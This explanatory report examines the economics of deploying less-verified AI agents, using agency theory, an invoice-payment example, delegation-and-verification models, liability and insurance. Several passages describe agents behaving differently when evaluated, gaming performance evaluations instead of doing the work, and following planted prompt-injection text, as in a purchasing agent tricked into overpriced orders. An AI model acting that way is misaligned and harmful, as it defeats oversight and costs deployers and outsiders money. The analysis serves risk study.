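# Deploying less-verified AI agents in critical roles when oversight is limited

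## What the deployment decision involves

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it run code, send messages, change records or make payments, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Companies and public bodies now use agents for customer service, software work, purchasing and parts of their finances. Some of this work does serious damage if it goes wrong. The people who give agents this work often have not tested them as thoroughly as they would like, and cannot watch everything they do. They have to decide whether to use the agents anyway, for which tasks, and how much checking to pay for.

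Organisations already use AI agents in roles that official guidance advises against. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, notes that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work. The agencies, however, advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

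### Agents and critical roles

There is no agreed test for what counts as an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm regulator, lists some common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed more definite criteria to choose thirty widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Each agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. A payment script that follows fixed rules would not meet the last criterion.

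A deployment decision is always about an agent in a particular role, because an agent's scope matters as much as its capability. Scope is the set of tasks, data, tools and permissions that an organisation gives the agent. A model that can only read the accounts is a much smaller risk than the same model with authority to make payments.

A critical role is a task whose failure causes large, spreading or irreversible loss. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) has a narrower definition for financial firms. It calls a function critical or important if its disruption or failure would materially impair a firm's financial performance, the soundness or continuity of its services, or its compliance with its licence and the law. Both definitions depend on the consequences of failure rather than the difficulty of the work. Much critical work is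 dull, such as paying invoices, changing access rights and reordering stock.

Criticality also varies within one job. Dayos, a company that sells agents for office work, describes in a case study for IMDA how it sorted its own IT tickets. It scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handled password resets and similar requests, about 60% of tickets, on its own. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnosed the fault and an engineer had to approve any fix before it ran. People handled the remaining 10%, including security changes.

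### What "less verified" means

Verification means checking whether an agent, or a piece of its output, is correct and safe to rely on. A less-verified agent is one whose reliability or intentions people have tested less than its role would normally require. A month of trial runs may be ample for an agent that summarises meetings but far too little for one that approves payments.

A deployer can be uncertain about an AI agent's reliability, its intentions, or both. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes the usual problem with human agents as one of motivation, as when a chief executive who could serve the shareholders serves personal interests instead. Kolt argues that the problem with AI agents is often competence. For example, a customer service agent might get the company's policy wrong in an unfamiliar case without being disloyal.

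Talk of an AI agent's intentions can sound like a claim about minds, but it needn't be one. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of personal agents that recommend purchases, assumes neither intentions nor a utility function. It treats the agent as a function from inputs to recommendations, and defines the problem as a pattern in the outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[p(r) \mid \theta = \text{high}] > \mathbb{E}[p(r) \mid \theta = \text{low}]$$

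Here $p(r)$ is the price of recommendation $r$ and $\theta$ is the user's financial position. If the inequality holds when the user never asked the agent to consider wealth, or asked it not to, then the agent is working against the user, regardless of its internal workings. In this behavioural sense, an agent's intentions are the results its behaviour consistently tends towards, including when nobody is testing it.

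*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) contains an economic model of how those results could go wrong. An agent splits a fixed capacity $A$ between useful work $a$ and an unauthorised task $b$, so that $A = a + b$. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and a proxy score that rises with $b$. In the paper's software example, the agent spends capacity on passing its performance evaluations without delivering the intended software. The model assumes this behaviour and does not measure how often real agents do it. However, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

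Testing an agent on more cases helps resolve doubts about its competence. For example, evaluators can count its mistakes on a few thousand old invoices with known answers. A clean score does much less to resolve doubts about its intentions, because an agent that behaves well only when tested would get the same score.

Some failures have features of both. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or an email, and the agent follows it as though its user had written it. This is a failure of competence, because the agent doesn't distinguish data from instructions. But while the attack works, the agent behaves as if it had the attacker's intentions.

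As far as outsiders can tell, most agents have had little testing. Of the thirty agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no public information on third-party testing. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on its tests) for the agent itself as well as for the underlying model. Agent-level testing matters because behaviour also depends on the tools, memory and planning software that a developer adds to the model. Sellers of business agents mostly offered evidence of compliance and data security, which is useful but doesn't show whether the agent does the job. These counts cover only public material, so a vendor may have tested its agent carefully without publishing the results, but a buyer who can't see them is in much the same position either way.

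### Where the oversight money goes

An oversight budget is the money, staff time and attention an organisation has for testing, monitoring and review. Some economists expect this checking to become the scarce resource as agents make the work itself cheap.

Before deployment, IMDA recommends testing whether the agent completes whole tasks accurately, follows policy and uses its tools properly. The organisation pays for this testing about once per version, and again when the vendor changes the model or the organisation widens the agent's scope, so the cost does not grow with the volume of work. Testing is also the only stage at which an organisation can find a bad agent before it affects anything real.

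Monitoring means watching an agent while it runs to detect and stop harmful actions. It costs money for as long as the agent works, and it has to keep up with the agent. IMDA warns that agents can act so quickly that oversight struggles to catch an unauthorised action before it causes harm.

Review is a check of one action or output by a person or an automated checker, so the work grows with every item checked. Its usefulness depends heavily on timing. The engineer's sign-off at Dayos comes before the fix runs and can prevent a mistake. The company also audits a sample of its fully automated tickets about every other week, after the agent has acted. Dayos could accept that delay because every action in that group is reversible. Auditing afterwards is less suitable for actions that are hard to reverse, such as a bank transfer to a fraudster's account.

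A check's miss rate is the share of harmful actions or errors that it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags. False alarms use up staff time that is needed to deal with real errors.

### Agency costs

Giving work to someone you can't fully watch is an old difficulty that economists call the principal–agent problem. The principal gives the agent a task and sees the results better than the conduct behind them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) gives a simple example. An employee digs in a goldmine, and the employer can't see how hard the employee digs, only whether the find is worth $2,000 or $500, which depends partly on luck. On a fixed wage, the employee gains nothing from the effort of digging hard, and so slacks off. If the employer pays nothing for a poor find and enough for a good one, digging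 hard becomes worthwhile for the employee, and the employer does better too.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave the costs of such arrangements their standard breakdown. Their subject was managers who run companies for shareholders, but their definition is broad: one party engages another to perform a service, and delegates some decision-making authority along with it. Agency costs are then a sum of three parts:

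- monitoring costs, which the principal pays to limit the agent's aberrant conduct;
- bonding costs, which the agent pays to guarantee that it won't harm the principal, or that the principal will get compensation if it does;
- residual loss, the money value of whatever gap still remains between the agent's decisions and the best ones for the principal.

Jensen and Meckling say in a footnote that monitoring includes budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules, along with observation. Monitoring in this sense therefore covers the whole oversight budget as well as permission limits.

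Residual loss is rarely zero, and trying to eliminate it is rarely sensible, because a principal who keeps adding checks eventually reaches one that costs more than the loss it prevents. The economic case for deploying an agent without full verification is that some errors cost more to find than to suffer. This is a good argument when somebody knows roughly what the errors cost and how often they happen, but with a less-verified agent, the error rate is uncertain.

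Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the scheme to AI agents. They argue that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, which removes the classical source of trouble but not the residual loss. Nobody can write an objective down completely, so an agent told to resolve tickets quickly will close them unresolved. The agent also reads sources that the principal never sees and would have rejected. The principal sees outcomes but not the steps that led to them, unless someone has kept a record. Incentive pay solves none of these problems, which leaves monitoring and bonding. Darapaneni and colleagues use "bonding" to mean constraints inside the agent that limit what it can do. A human agent pays its own bonding costs, whereas the vendor or the deploying firm pays them for an AI agent.

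"No interests of its own" is too strong as a planning assumption, because nobody knows whether it is true of an agent whose intentions are untested. The argument holds without it, since gaps in instructions, information and observation cause losses even when the agent behaves perfectly. Bad intentions would add to those losses.

### How an AI agent differs from an employee

A fast agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone reviews its work. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent with authority to reorder supplies up to 50,000 rupees at a time. A vendor's catalogue page contains planted text instructing the reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. They argue that a clerk who misread the page would make only one bad order. A clerk can also repeat a mistake for weeks,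 but works more slowly, and a colleague may ask about the price.

Copying also affects the deployment decision. Kolt cites the point that a developer can duplicate a single trained system as often as it likes, so instances of the same model can run at the same time or across many organisations. Ten copies largely share the same blind spots, while those of ten human clerks differ. This leads to correlated failure, the tendency of several agents or checkers to fail on the same cases. The overlap is imperfect because a language model can behave differently on repeated trials of the same prompt, as Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. One advantage of copying is that a test of one copy is informative about all of them, which is not true of clerks.

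The goldmine contract works because the employee wants money. Kolt, following the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, observes that an AI system maximises whatever its programmers made it maximise, which may not include money. Fines, prison and disgrace would not obviously deter it either. Designers could give an agent a stake in its own funds, but this would create the conflict of interest that the contract was supposed to solve.

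Several recent papers dispute parts of this. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models an agent's utility as the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task, on the grounds that agents are likely to reflect the trade-offs of the companies that sell them. On this view the provider does have pay at stake, and a contract can tie that pay to performance. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) goes further and treats tenure, retained memory and reputation as features that a designer can build in, so that an agent with a continuing identity has something to lose. The paper also states that such a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it, which needs to be measured. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that the law could hold an agent itself to account only if it were a distinct agent with stable, coherent goals, to which a court could attribute actions.

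These are reasons to write a better contract with the vendor, but weak reasons to rely on the threat of dismissal to control the agent, particularly if it is an ordinary product that nobody designed to respond to such terms. Under US law, according to Gabison and Xian, an organisation can be liable for negligent selection if it takes too little care in choosing an agent, and for negligent supervision if it takes too little care in overseeing one. Much of their analysis rests on hypothetical cases, and they also discuss arguments for holding providers strictly liable for defective products.

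### An invented example: paying invoices

A hypothetical firm pays 10,000 supplier invoices a month and loses an average of $2,000 on each wrong payment. It can give the work to a clerk or to one of two agents.

| Who handles the invoice | Cost per invoice | Share of invoices with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $12.00 | 0.4% |
| Older, well-tested agent | $3.00 | 1% |
| New, little-tested agent | $0.50 | 0.5% (the firm's belief) |

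The firm can also spend $8 an invoice to have a person check the result. The check catches 70% of errors.

A firm of this size can absorb a single $2,000 loss. The role is critical because the same fault can affect many invoices before anyone notices, and because money is hard to recover once it has been paid. The new agent's estimated error rate of 0.5% is also less reliable than the other two rates, because the firm has seen little of this agent's work. The true rate could be lower or much higher. The estimate also covers only competence on ordinary invoices. It does not account for an agent that behaves differently after the trial, or for a supplier who hides an instruction in a PDF.

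## Economic models of when to deploy without full checking

The firm that pays 10,000 invoices a month can begin by working out what each option costs on average, once it counts the errors. For one invoice:

$$\text{expected cost} = \text{execution} + \text{checking} + (\text{error rate} \times \text{miss rate} \times \text{loss per error})$$

The miss rate is 1 without a check and 0.3 with the firm's $8 check.

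| Option | Execution | Checking | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $12.00 | – | $8.00 | $20.00 |
| Older agent, unchecked | $3.00 | – | $20.00 | $23.00 |
| Older agent, checked | $3.00 | $8.00 | $6.00 | $17.00 |
| New agent, unchecked | $0.50 | – | $10.00 | $10.50 |
| New agent, checked | $0.50 | $8.00 | $3.00 | $11.50 |

On these figures, the firm should use the new agent without checking its work. A check would prevent 0.7 × 0.005 × $2,000 = $7 of losses per invoice, but it costs $8. On the older agent, the same check prevents $14 of losses and makes that agent cheaper than the clerk. The firm would therefore check the agent it has tested well but not the one it hardly knows. This seemingly backwards result arises because the calculation represents an agent's reliability only by the firm's estimate of its error rate.

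Skipping the check is a close call, because checking becomes worth its price once the new agent's true error rate passes 0.57%, barely above the firm's estimate. Choosing the agent over the clerk is a fairly robust decision, because the agent stays cheaper until its error rate passes 0.975% without checks, or about 1.9% with them.

Uncertainty about the error rate doesn't change the expected cost if the average rate stays the same. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 90% chance that the new agent gets 0.3% of invoices wrong and a 10% chance that it gets 2.3% wrong. The average is still 0.5%, and the expected cost is still $10.50 an invoice. But in the bad case the firm loses $460,000 a month on wrong payments, and the older agent with checks would have cost much less. If the firm knew the true rate in advance, it could choose the cheapest option in each case, and its average cost would fall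 to $7.55 an invoice. That would save almost $30,000 a month, which is a rough ceiling for its testing budget. How many invoices it must test to get a reliable rate is a separate statistical question.

The formula also treats the error rate as a fixed property of the agent. This is reasonable for honest mistakes but not for fraud, because a supplier who learns that nobody checks the agent's payments has a reason to send more invoices with planted instructions. Checks also deter fraud, and the $7 figure does not include that benefit.

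### When the person delegating bears only part of the loss

In the example, one firm makes every choice and bears every loss. In a real firm, the employee who gives a task to an AI system often also decides how carefully to check the result, and doesn't bear most of the losses from mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models that employee's choices.

The worker chooses $d$, the probability of handing a task to the AI, and $s$, the effort that goes into checking what comes back. Both run from 0 to 1. A worker who finds an error does the task again by hand. The worker succeeds at the task with probability $p_w$ and the AI with probability $p_a$, and checking effort $s$ detects an AI error with probability $\phi(s)$. The chance that the task ends up right is

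$$p(d,s) = (1-d)\,p_w + d\,p_a + d\,(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

The first term covers tasks the worker does by hand, and the second covers tasks the AI gets right. The last covers AI errors that the worker catches and then manages to fix. The expected cost is

$$\text{cost}(d,s) = (1-d)\,C_w + d\,\big(C_a + C_v(s) + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,C_w\big)$$

where $C_w$ is the cost of doing the task by hand, $C_a$ the cost of running the AI and $C_v(s)$ the cost of checking. Catching an error is expensive, because the worker then pays $C_w$ after all.

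The worker gains $b_W$ from a success and loses $\ell_W$ from a failure. The institution has its own stakes, $b_I$ and $\ell_I$, and bears a fraction $\xi$ of the worker's cost, for example through higher pay for a heavier workload:

$$U_W = b_W\,p - \ell_W(1-p) - \text{cost}, \qquad U_I = b_I\,p - \ell_I(1-p) - \xi\,\text{cost}$$

The worker picks $d$ and $s$ to maximise $U_W$, and the institution has to live with the resulting $U_I$.

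By default, Huang and colleagues assume that the AI costs nothing to run but is a little less reliable than the worker, with $p_a = 0.65$, $p_w = 0.75$ and $C_a = 0$. The worker's stakes are 8 and 6, the institution's are 14 and 12, and $\xi$ is 0.3. Workers differ in execution efficiency $\beta$, which sets the cost of manual work, $C_w = 5(1-\beta)$, and in checking ability $\alpha$, which sets how much they detect with effort $s$, $\phi(s) = 1 - 1/(1+2\alpha s)$. Effort $s$ costs $s$.

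For a worker with an efficiency of 0.5, manual work costs 2.5, and the options come out as follows.

| What the worker does | Chance of success | Net benefit to worker | Net benefit to institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegates and checks (checking ability 0.5) | 76% | 3.55 | 7.34 |

Unchecked delegation leaves the worker 1.1 better off and the institution 1.85 worse off. The worker saves 2.5 in effort but loses 0.1 × (8 + 6) = 1.4 because the failure rate rises by ten percentage points. The institution loses 0.1 × (14 + 12) = 2.6 from the same rise and recovers only 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 from the saved effort.

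This worker checks the AI's output only if their checking ability, $\alpha$, is high enough. Catching an AI error is worth 0.75 × 14 − 2.5 = 8 to the worker, after accounting for the chance that redoing the task fails and the effort it takes. The AI errs 35% of the time, so perfect detection would be worth 2.8 per task. The first small amount of checking effort raises the chance of detecting an error by $2\alpha$ per unit and reduces the worker's payoff by 1 per unit, so checking is worthwhile only if $2.8 \times 2\alpha$ exceeds 1. Workers with $\alpha$ below about 0.18 therefore don't check.

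Above an ability of 0.18, checking effort rises gradually from zero, but ability must exceed about 0.37 before the institution does better than it would with manual work. Workers between those two values check less than their employer needs. They estimate the odds correctly and are neither lazy nor overconfident in the model, but they act on stakes that differ from their employer's.

### Why behaviour jumps

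For any fixed checking effort, the worker's net benefit is a straight line in $d$:

$$U_W(d,s) = f_W(s)\,d + g_W$$

Here $g_W$ is the value of doing everything by hand and $f_W(s)$ is what the worker gains by delegating. If $f_W(s)$ is positive at the best available effort, the worker does best to delegate everything. If it is negative, the worker does best to delegate nothing. So a small change that flips the sign of $f_W$ moves the worker from delegating everything to delegating nothing, or the reverse.

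With the default numbers, workers who are poor at checking switch from doing every task by hand to delegating every task unchecked when their efficiency falls below 0.72. Each task done by a worker at 0.73 is worth about 7.1 to the institution, while each task delegated by a worker at 0.71 is worth 4.9. An employer who tracked only average efficiency would see almost no difference between the two workers.

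A better AI can cause the same switch. A worker with an efficiency of 0.8 and a checking ability of 0.1 works by hand and produces 7.2 for the institution. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, this worker starts to delegate without checking, and the institution's benefit drops to 6.2. Even the improved AI is less reliable than the worker. Training people to check can also reduce the institution's benefit, though by less. At the same efficiency, a worker whose checking ability rises just above 0.35 switches from manual work to delegating with a fair amount of checking, and the institution's benefit falls by about 0.2.

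The cliff is partly an artefact of the straight line. When Huang and colleagues add an extra cost of $0.1d^2$, which makes heavy delegation progressively less attractive, the cliff becomes a steep slope. Among workers who don't check, delegation then goes from nothing to everything as efficiency falls from 0.72 to 0.68. The direction of the results stays the same, as it does in their other variations. The exact thresholds deserve less weight, because they chose the default numbers to make such thresholds visible.

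Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data, using chest X-ray readings by 33 clinicians with and without an AI's output. They describe this as a mapping from data to parameters, not as a validation. One clinician, judged on 38 cases, matched the experts on every condition in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, which scored 36.8% by itself. The clinician also spent about a third less time per case with the AI. These results fit what the model would lead one to expect, but the drop in accuracy amounts to two cases. The study also assigned the clinician to use the AI, so it can't show whether people switch abruptly when they have a choice.

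One remedy is for the employer to pay for checking, if it can observe it. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, the worker with 0.5 efficiency starts to check at an ability of about 0.14 instead of 0.18. Another is to raise the worker's stake in the outcome. That worker's combined stake in success and failure starts at 14 and must reach 25 before unchecked delegation stops being better for them than manual work. The employer's own stake is 26, so the worker would have to care about the result almost as much as the employer does.

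### Who pays when a firm skips the check

A firm can be in the same position toward outsiders as that worker is toward the employer. Suppose only the older invoice agent is on the market, and half of each $2,000 loss falls on suppliers who go unpaid. The firm's own expected cost per invoice is then $13 without the check, $14 with it and $16 for the clerk, so the firm skips the check. This saves the firm $1 per invoice but raises the suppliers' expected loss from $3 to $10, so the combined expected cost rises from $17 to $23.

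Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around choices like this one. They give every task $i$ a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

$$c_A(i) = \frac{\mathcal{H}_i}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})}, \qquad c_H(i) = \frac{w \cdot t_{fb}(i)}{S_{nm}}$$

The cost to automate rises with the task's complexity $\mathcal{H}_i$ and falls as computing power $K_C$, public knowledge $A$ and a firm's private data $K_{IP}$ grow. The cost to verify is the expert's wage $w$ times the feedback delay $t_{fb}$, divided by the expert's experience $S_{nm}$. Feedback delay is the time until the true outcome is known, which is milliseconds for an error in computer code and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues include it because whoever signs off on a decision is responsible for it until then.

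A firm automates a task when the cost of automating it, $c_A$, is below the human wage. It can afford to verify the result when the cost of verification, $c_H$, is below its verification budget $B$, the most it is willing to pay for safety on that task. These two comparisons divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify ($c_H < B$) | Too expensive to verify ($c_H \geq B$) |
|---|---|---|
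| **Cheap to automate** ($c_A < w$) | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** ($c_A \geq w$) | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top but doesn't move them to the left. Tasks with slow feedback therefore tend to end up in the runaway risk zone, where firms can use agents cheaply but can't afford to check whether the agents work.

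The name "runaway risk zone" is a little misleading. The new invoice agent falls in the zone because its check costs $8 and is worth only $7, but skipping that check is the right decision if the firm bears the whole loss and has the error rate right. The older agent is more worrying. Its check is worth $14 to everyone together but only $7 to a firm that bears half the loss, so the agent falls in the zone only because others bear the rest.

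Catalini and colleagues describe the firm's choice of budget as a minimisation:

$$\min_{B \geq 0}\; \mathcal{C}(B) + \ell\,(1-\tau)\,(1-s_v(B))\,L_a$$

$\mathcal{C}(B)$ is spending on verification, $L_a$ is the amount of work that agents do, and $s_v$ is the share of that work that somebody can affordably verify. Alignment, $\tau$, measures how closely agents follow human intent on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\ell$ is the price the firm pays for harm that its checks don't prevent. A firm spends more on checking when $\ell$ rises or when it deploys more agents, and less when it believes its agents are well aligned. As $\ell$ approaches zero, checking falls to the minimum feasible level. Competition further weakens the incentive to check, because one firm's checking produces tools and know-how that its rivals can use for free.

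The collapse to a minimum depends on leaving out one motive for checking. In the fuller profit function behind this formula, verification also raises the output that the firm can sell, so a firm with no liability would still do some checking. Omitting this motive is reasonable where customers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, and Catalini and colleagues argue that they often can't, because bad output looks like good output until feedback arrives. Omitting it is less reasonable for work such as customer service, where the customer may notice bad work straight away.

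The model depends even more on another assumption, that only verified agent labour adds to the economy's capacity in its production function. But if the firm is right about its new agent, 99.5% of the unchecked payments go to the right supplier in the right amount, and the firm benefits from them whether or not anyone checks. The model therefore overstates the waste in ordinary paperwork, and works best for tasks where a few unseen failures outweigh all the routine successes.

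### Whether checking stays expensive

Catalini and colleagues' argument depends on human checking remaining costly while automation gets cheaper. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes the time a person needs to check AI's work as fixed by biology. In the paper itself, though, better monitoring tools can shorten the feedback delay and simulated practice can add to experience, both of which reduce $c_H$.

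The paper also contains a reason to expect checking to get more expensive. People learn to spot errors by doing routine work, and agents are taking over the routine work. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at the level

$$S_{nm}^{*} = \frac{T_m + T_{sim}}{\delta}$$

where $T_m$ is time spent on routine work, $T_{sim}$ is time spent in simulated practice and $\delta$ is the rate at which experience fades. If automation halves routine work and nobody adds practice, experience eventually halves, and the cost of a check doubles at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues point to a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the story, though it measures jobs and not anyone's ability to check. Expert wages may rise as well. If they grow faster than experience does, the most experienced reviewers cost more per check even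 though they work faster.

The formula for $c_H$ also has a weakness: it multiplies the wage by the whole feedback delay, as if the reviewer were paid for all of that time. A person can compare an invoice with a purchase order in a few minutes, even if a fraud would otherwise take six months to surface. For many tasks, the delay determines how long an undetected error does damage but has little effect on the cost of checking. Catalini and colleagues recognise that some outputs are much easier to check than to produce, and give mathematical proofs and protein structures as examples.

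Automated checking is already cheap. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to check long tasks and select among several attempts at them. Selection costs $1.44 of computing per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8. With Flash, it costs a tenth as much as a rival method that uses a language model as the verifier, and it yields twice the improvement. These tasks are not invoices, but if a check on the new invoice agent cost $1.44 instead of the firm's $8, it would pay for itself by catching 15% of the errors.

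That percentage is easy to reach only if the checker can detect the errors. *VeriHarness* also records claims on which all ten attempts gave the same wrong answer and the checker upheld it. Catalini and colleagues call AI verification of AI a tempting shortcut for this reason. They represent the danger with a multiplier, $\kappa_{corr}$, which speeds up the loss of alignment when an AI does the checking and which they assume is much greater than 1. They do not estimate the multiplier, but their conclusion that cheap automated checks produce false confidence depends on its size, which in practice will vary with how much the agent and its checker have in common.

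*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theoretical paper about how firms assemble work from outside AI services, argues that agents reduce the cost of putting work together more than the cost of defending the result. But where checking is hard only because nobody has invested in evaluation tools, the paper expects it to become easier as the tools improve. On that view, invoices and software tests should become cheaper to verify, while work that depends on professional judgement or on causes that are hard to trace may stay expensive to verify. A model that uses a single cost curve for all human checking would miss this difference.

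Published criticism of Catalini and colleagues' paper has been milder than these gaps might warrant. Farsight, a magazine of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, complains that the paper "fails its titular promise of simplicity" but otherwise praises its clarity. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the paper is unfinished. Their core model takes the wage and the verification budget as given, and they leave the full mathematics of its extensions, including the ones on liability and AI checkers, to a later version. The mechanism they propose for why firms skip checks is persuasive, but they do not estimate how much unverified work firms deploy or what that work costs other people.

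In both models, checking also applies evenly to a whole class of tasks. A firm that can tell which invoices are risky could check only those and get much more from the same checking budget.

### Liability and insurance

If firms skip checks because others bear part of the loss, the natural remedy is to make firms pay for that part. In the example with the older agent, the check is worth $14 times the share of the loss the firm bears. The firm starts checking when that share passes 57%. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules and compulsory insurance for this reason. Catalini told MIT Sloan that calls to restrict AI to assisting human workers are unlikely to withstand competitive pressure, and that policymakers should work on incentives instead.

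The type of liability matters as much as the amount. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If wrong payments harm only outsiders, and a court considers a check reasonable when it costs less than it saves, a firm that checks every invoice has met its duty and owes nothing for the errors it misses. It could then choose an agent that gets 5% of invoices wrong, because the agent costs the firm $8.50 an invoice and the clerk costs it $12. Including the outsiders' losses, the agent would cost $38.50 an invoice and the clerk $20. A negligence rule therefore encourages the firm to check invoices but doesn't discourage it from using a bad agent.

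In the US, the claim of negligent selection partly fills that gap. Gabison and Xian also describe vicarious liability, under which a principal is liable for the wrongs an agent commits within the scope of its job, even if the principal was careful. It applies to employees but generally not to independent contractors, and courts distinguish the two by the contract and by how much control the principal exercised. Whether courts will treat AI agents like employees is unsettled. If they do, a deployer that controls its agent closely may bear more of the loss than one that leaves it alone, which could discourage close supervision.

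Product liability can instead make the vendor responsible. Gabison and Xian explain that in the US, a person harmed by a defective product can claim against anyone in the supply chain. The economic argument for making the provider pay is that the provider can often prevent a defect more cheaply than the customer, who may be unable to detect the fault or change how the agent works. Providers reply that they can't foresee every use to which customers will put an agent. Providers and customers can divide the risk by contract, but only once they know what the law would otherwise require.

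The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will change that starting point for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of fault, and a court can presume the defect where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control takes on the maker's liability, which could include a deployer that rebuilds an agent for its own purposes. The directive would do little for the invoice firm, though, because it compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, and excludes purely financial losses and property used only for business. A company whose agent pays the wrong account still depends on its contract with the vendor and on national law.

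Insurance turns an uncertain loss into a regular cost. An insurer that accepted the firm's 0.5% estimate would need to charge at least $10 an invoice to cover the new agent's errors. If it feared the rate was 1.5%, it would need $30, and the clerk would be the better choice. A premium that falls when the firm tests or checks its agent encourages the firm to do so, while a flat premium discourages it because the firm pays for the check and the insurer gets the benefit.

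Some insurers prefer to exclude AI risks rather than price them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability cover. Because such clauses are optional, whether an agent is covered depends on the deployer's own policies. An exclusion leaves the deployer liable for the loss, which gives it more reason to check the agent, provided it has the money to pay. If losses exceed the firm's assets, those it harmed bear the rest.

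Catalini and colleagues expect vendors to sell guaranteed outcomes, where the customer pays for invoices the agent pays correctly and the vendor covers the mistakes. A vendor's willingness to offer this would also help the buyer judge the agent's reliability. A vendor that believed its agent's error rate was 0.5% could cover every loss for a little over $10 an invoice, so a refusal to do it for $15 would be a reason to doubt that rate. The guarantee protects the customer only as far as the vendor can pay, and a fault in a widely used agent could bring claims from all of its customers in the same week.

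## Models for dividing a fixed review budget

A firm that checks every invoice the same way spends most of its effort on invoices that were already correct. The new agent makes about 50 errors in 10,000 invoices, which cost the firm $100,000 a month. Suppose the riskiest 20% of invoices, perhaps those from new suppliers or with changed bank details, contain 80% of the errors. The options below use an $8 check that catches 70% of errors.

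| Invoices checked | Cost of checks | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 20% | $16,000 | $56,000 | $40,000 |
| Other 80% | $64,000 | $14,000 | –$50,000 |
| All | $80,000 | $70,000 | –$10,000 |

In the risky fifth of invoices, one in 50 is wrong, and a check prevents $28 of losses on average. Among the rest, one in 800 is wrong, and a check prevents $1.75. The earlier estimate of $7 per check was the average across all invoices.

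Even a weak ranking can be useful. Checking a random 20% of invoices would cost the firm $16,000 and avoid $14,000 of losses, so selective checking saves money once the chosen fifth holds more than about 23% of the errors. But a mediocre ranking still wastes much of the budget. If the chosen fifth held 40% of the errors, the same $16,000 would avoid only $28,000 of losses.

### When the risk ranking is wrong

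A firm might give each item a risk score and send the highest-scoring items to a reviewer. This works well only if the same score means about the same risk for every kind of item. For example, an agent's stated confidence could be a good guide to errors on domestic invoices but useless on foreign ones.

Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, tested this assumption on three small language models that answered programming and mathematics problems. The score measured how unsure a model had been about its own words. Yang compared ranking all answers together, by score divided by expected checking cost, with ranking them separately within four groups based on that cost. The table shows the share of checks that found an error when the budget was 10% of the cost of checking every answer.

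| Problems and model | Random checks | Single ranking | Separate rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Qwen3-8B | 55% | 64% | 67% |
| Programming, LLaMA3-8B | 63% | 71% | 88% |
| Programming, GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 51% | 59% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 24% | 52% | 32% |
| Mathematics, LLaMA3-8B | 61% | 85% | 80% |

Separate rankings gained up to 17 points on the programming problems and lost up to 20 on the mathematics problems. For GPT-4o-mini, the single ranking was no better than chance.

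A single ranking can misdirect checks, as it did with Qwen3's programming answers. With a 20% budget, it selected 31% of the answers in the cheapest group for review, where 42% were wrong, but only 15% of those in the most expensive group, where 71% were wrong. Separate rankings selected about 19% of each. Giving every group a similar share wastes checks if the single ranking already sends them to the right places, which is probably what happened with mathematics. Yang also tried adjusting the single ranking as results came in, but this didn't reliably beat the fixed version.

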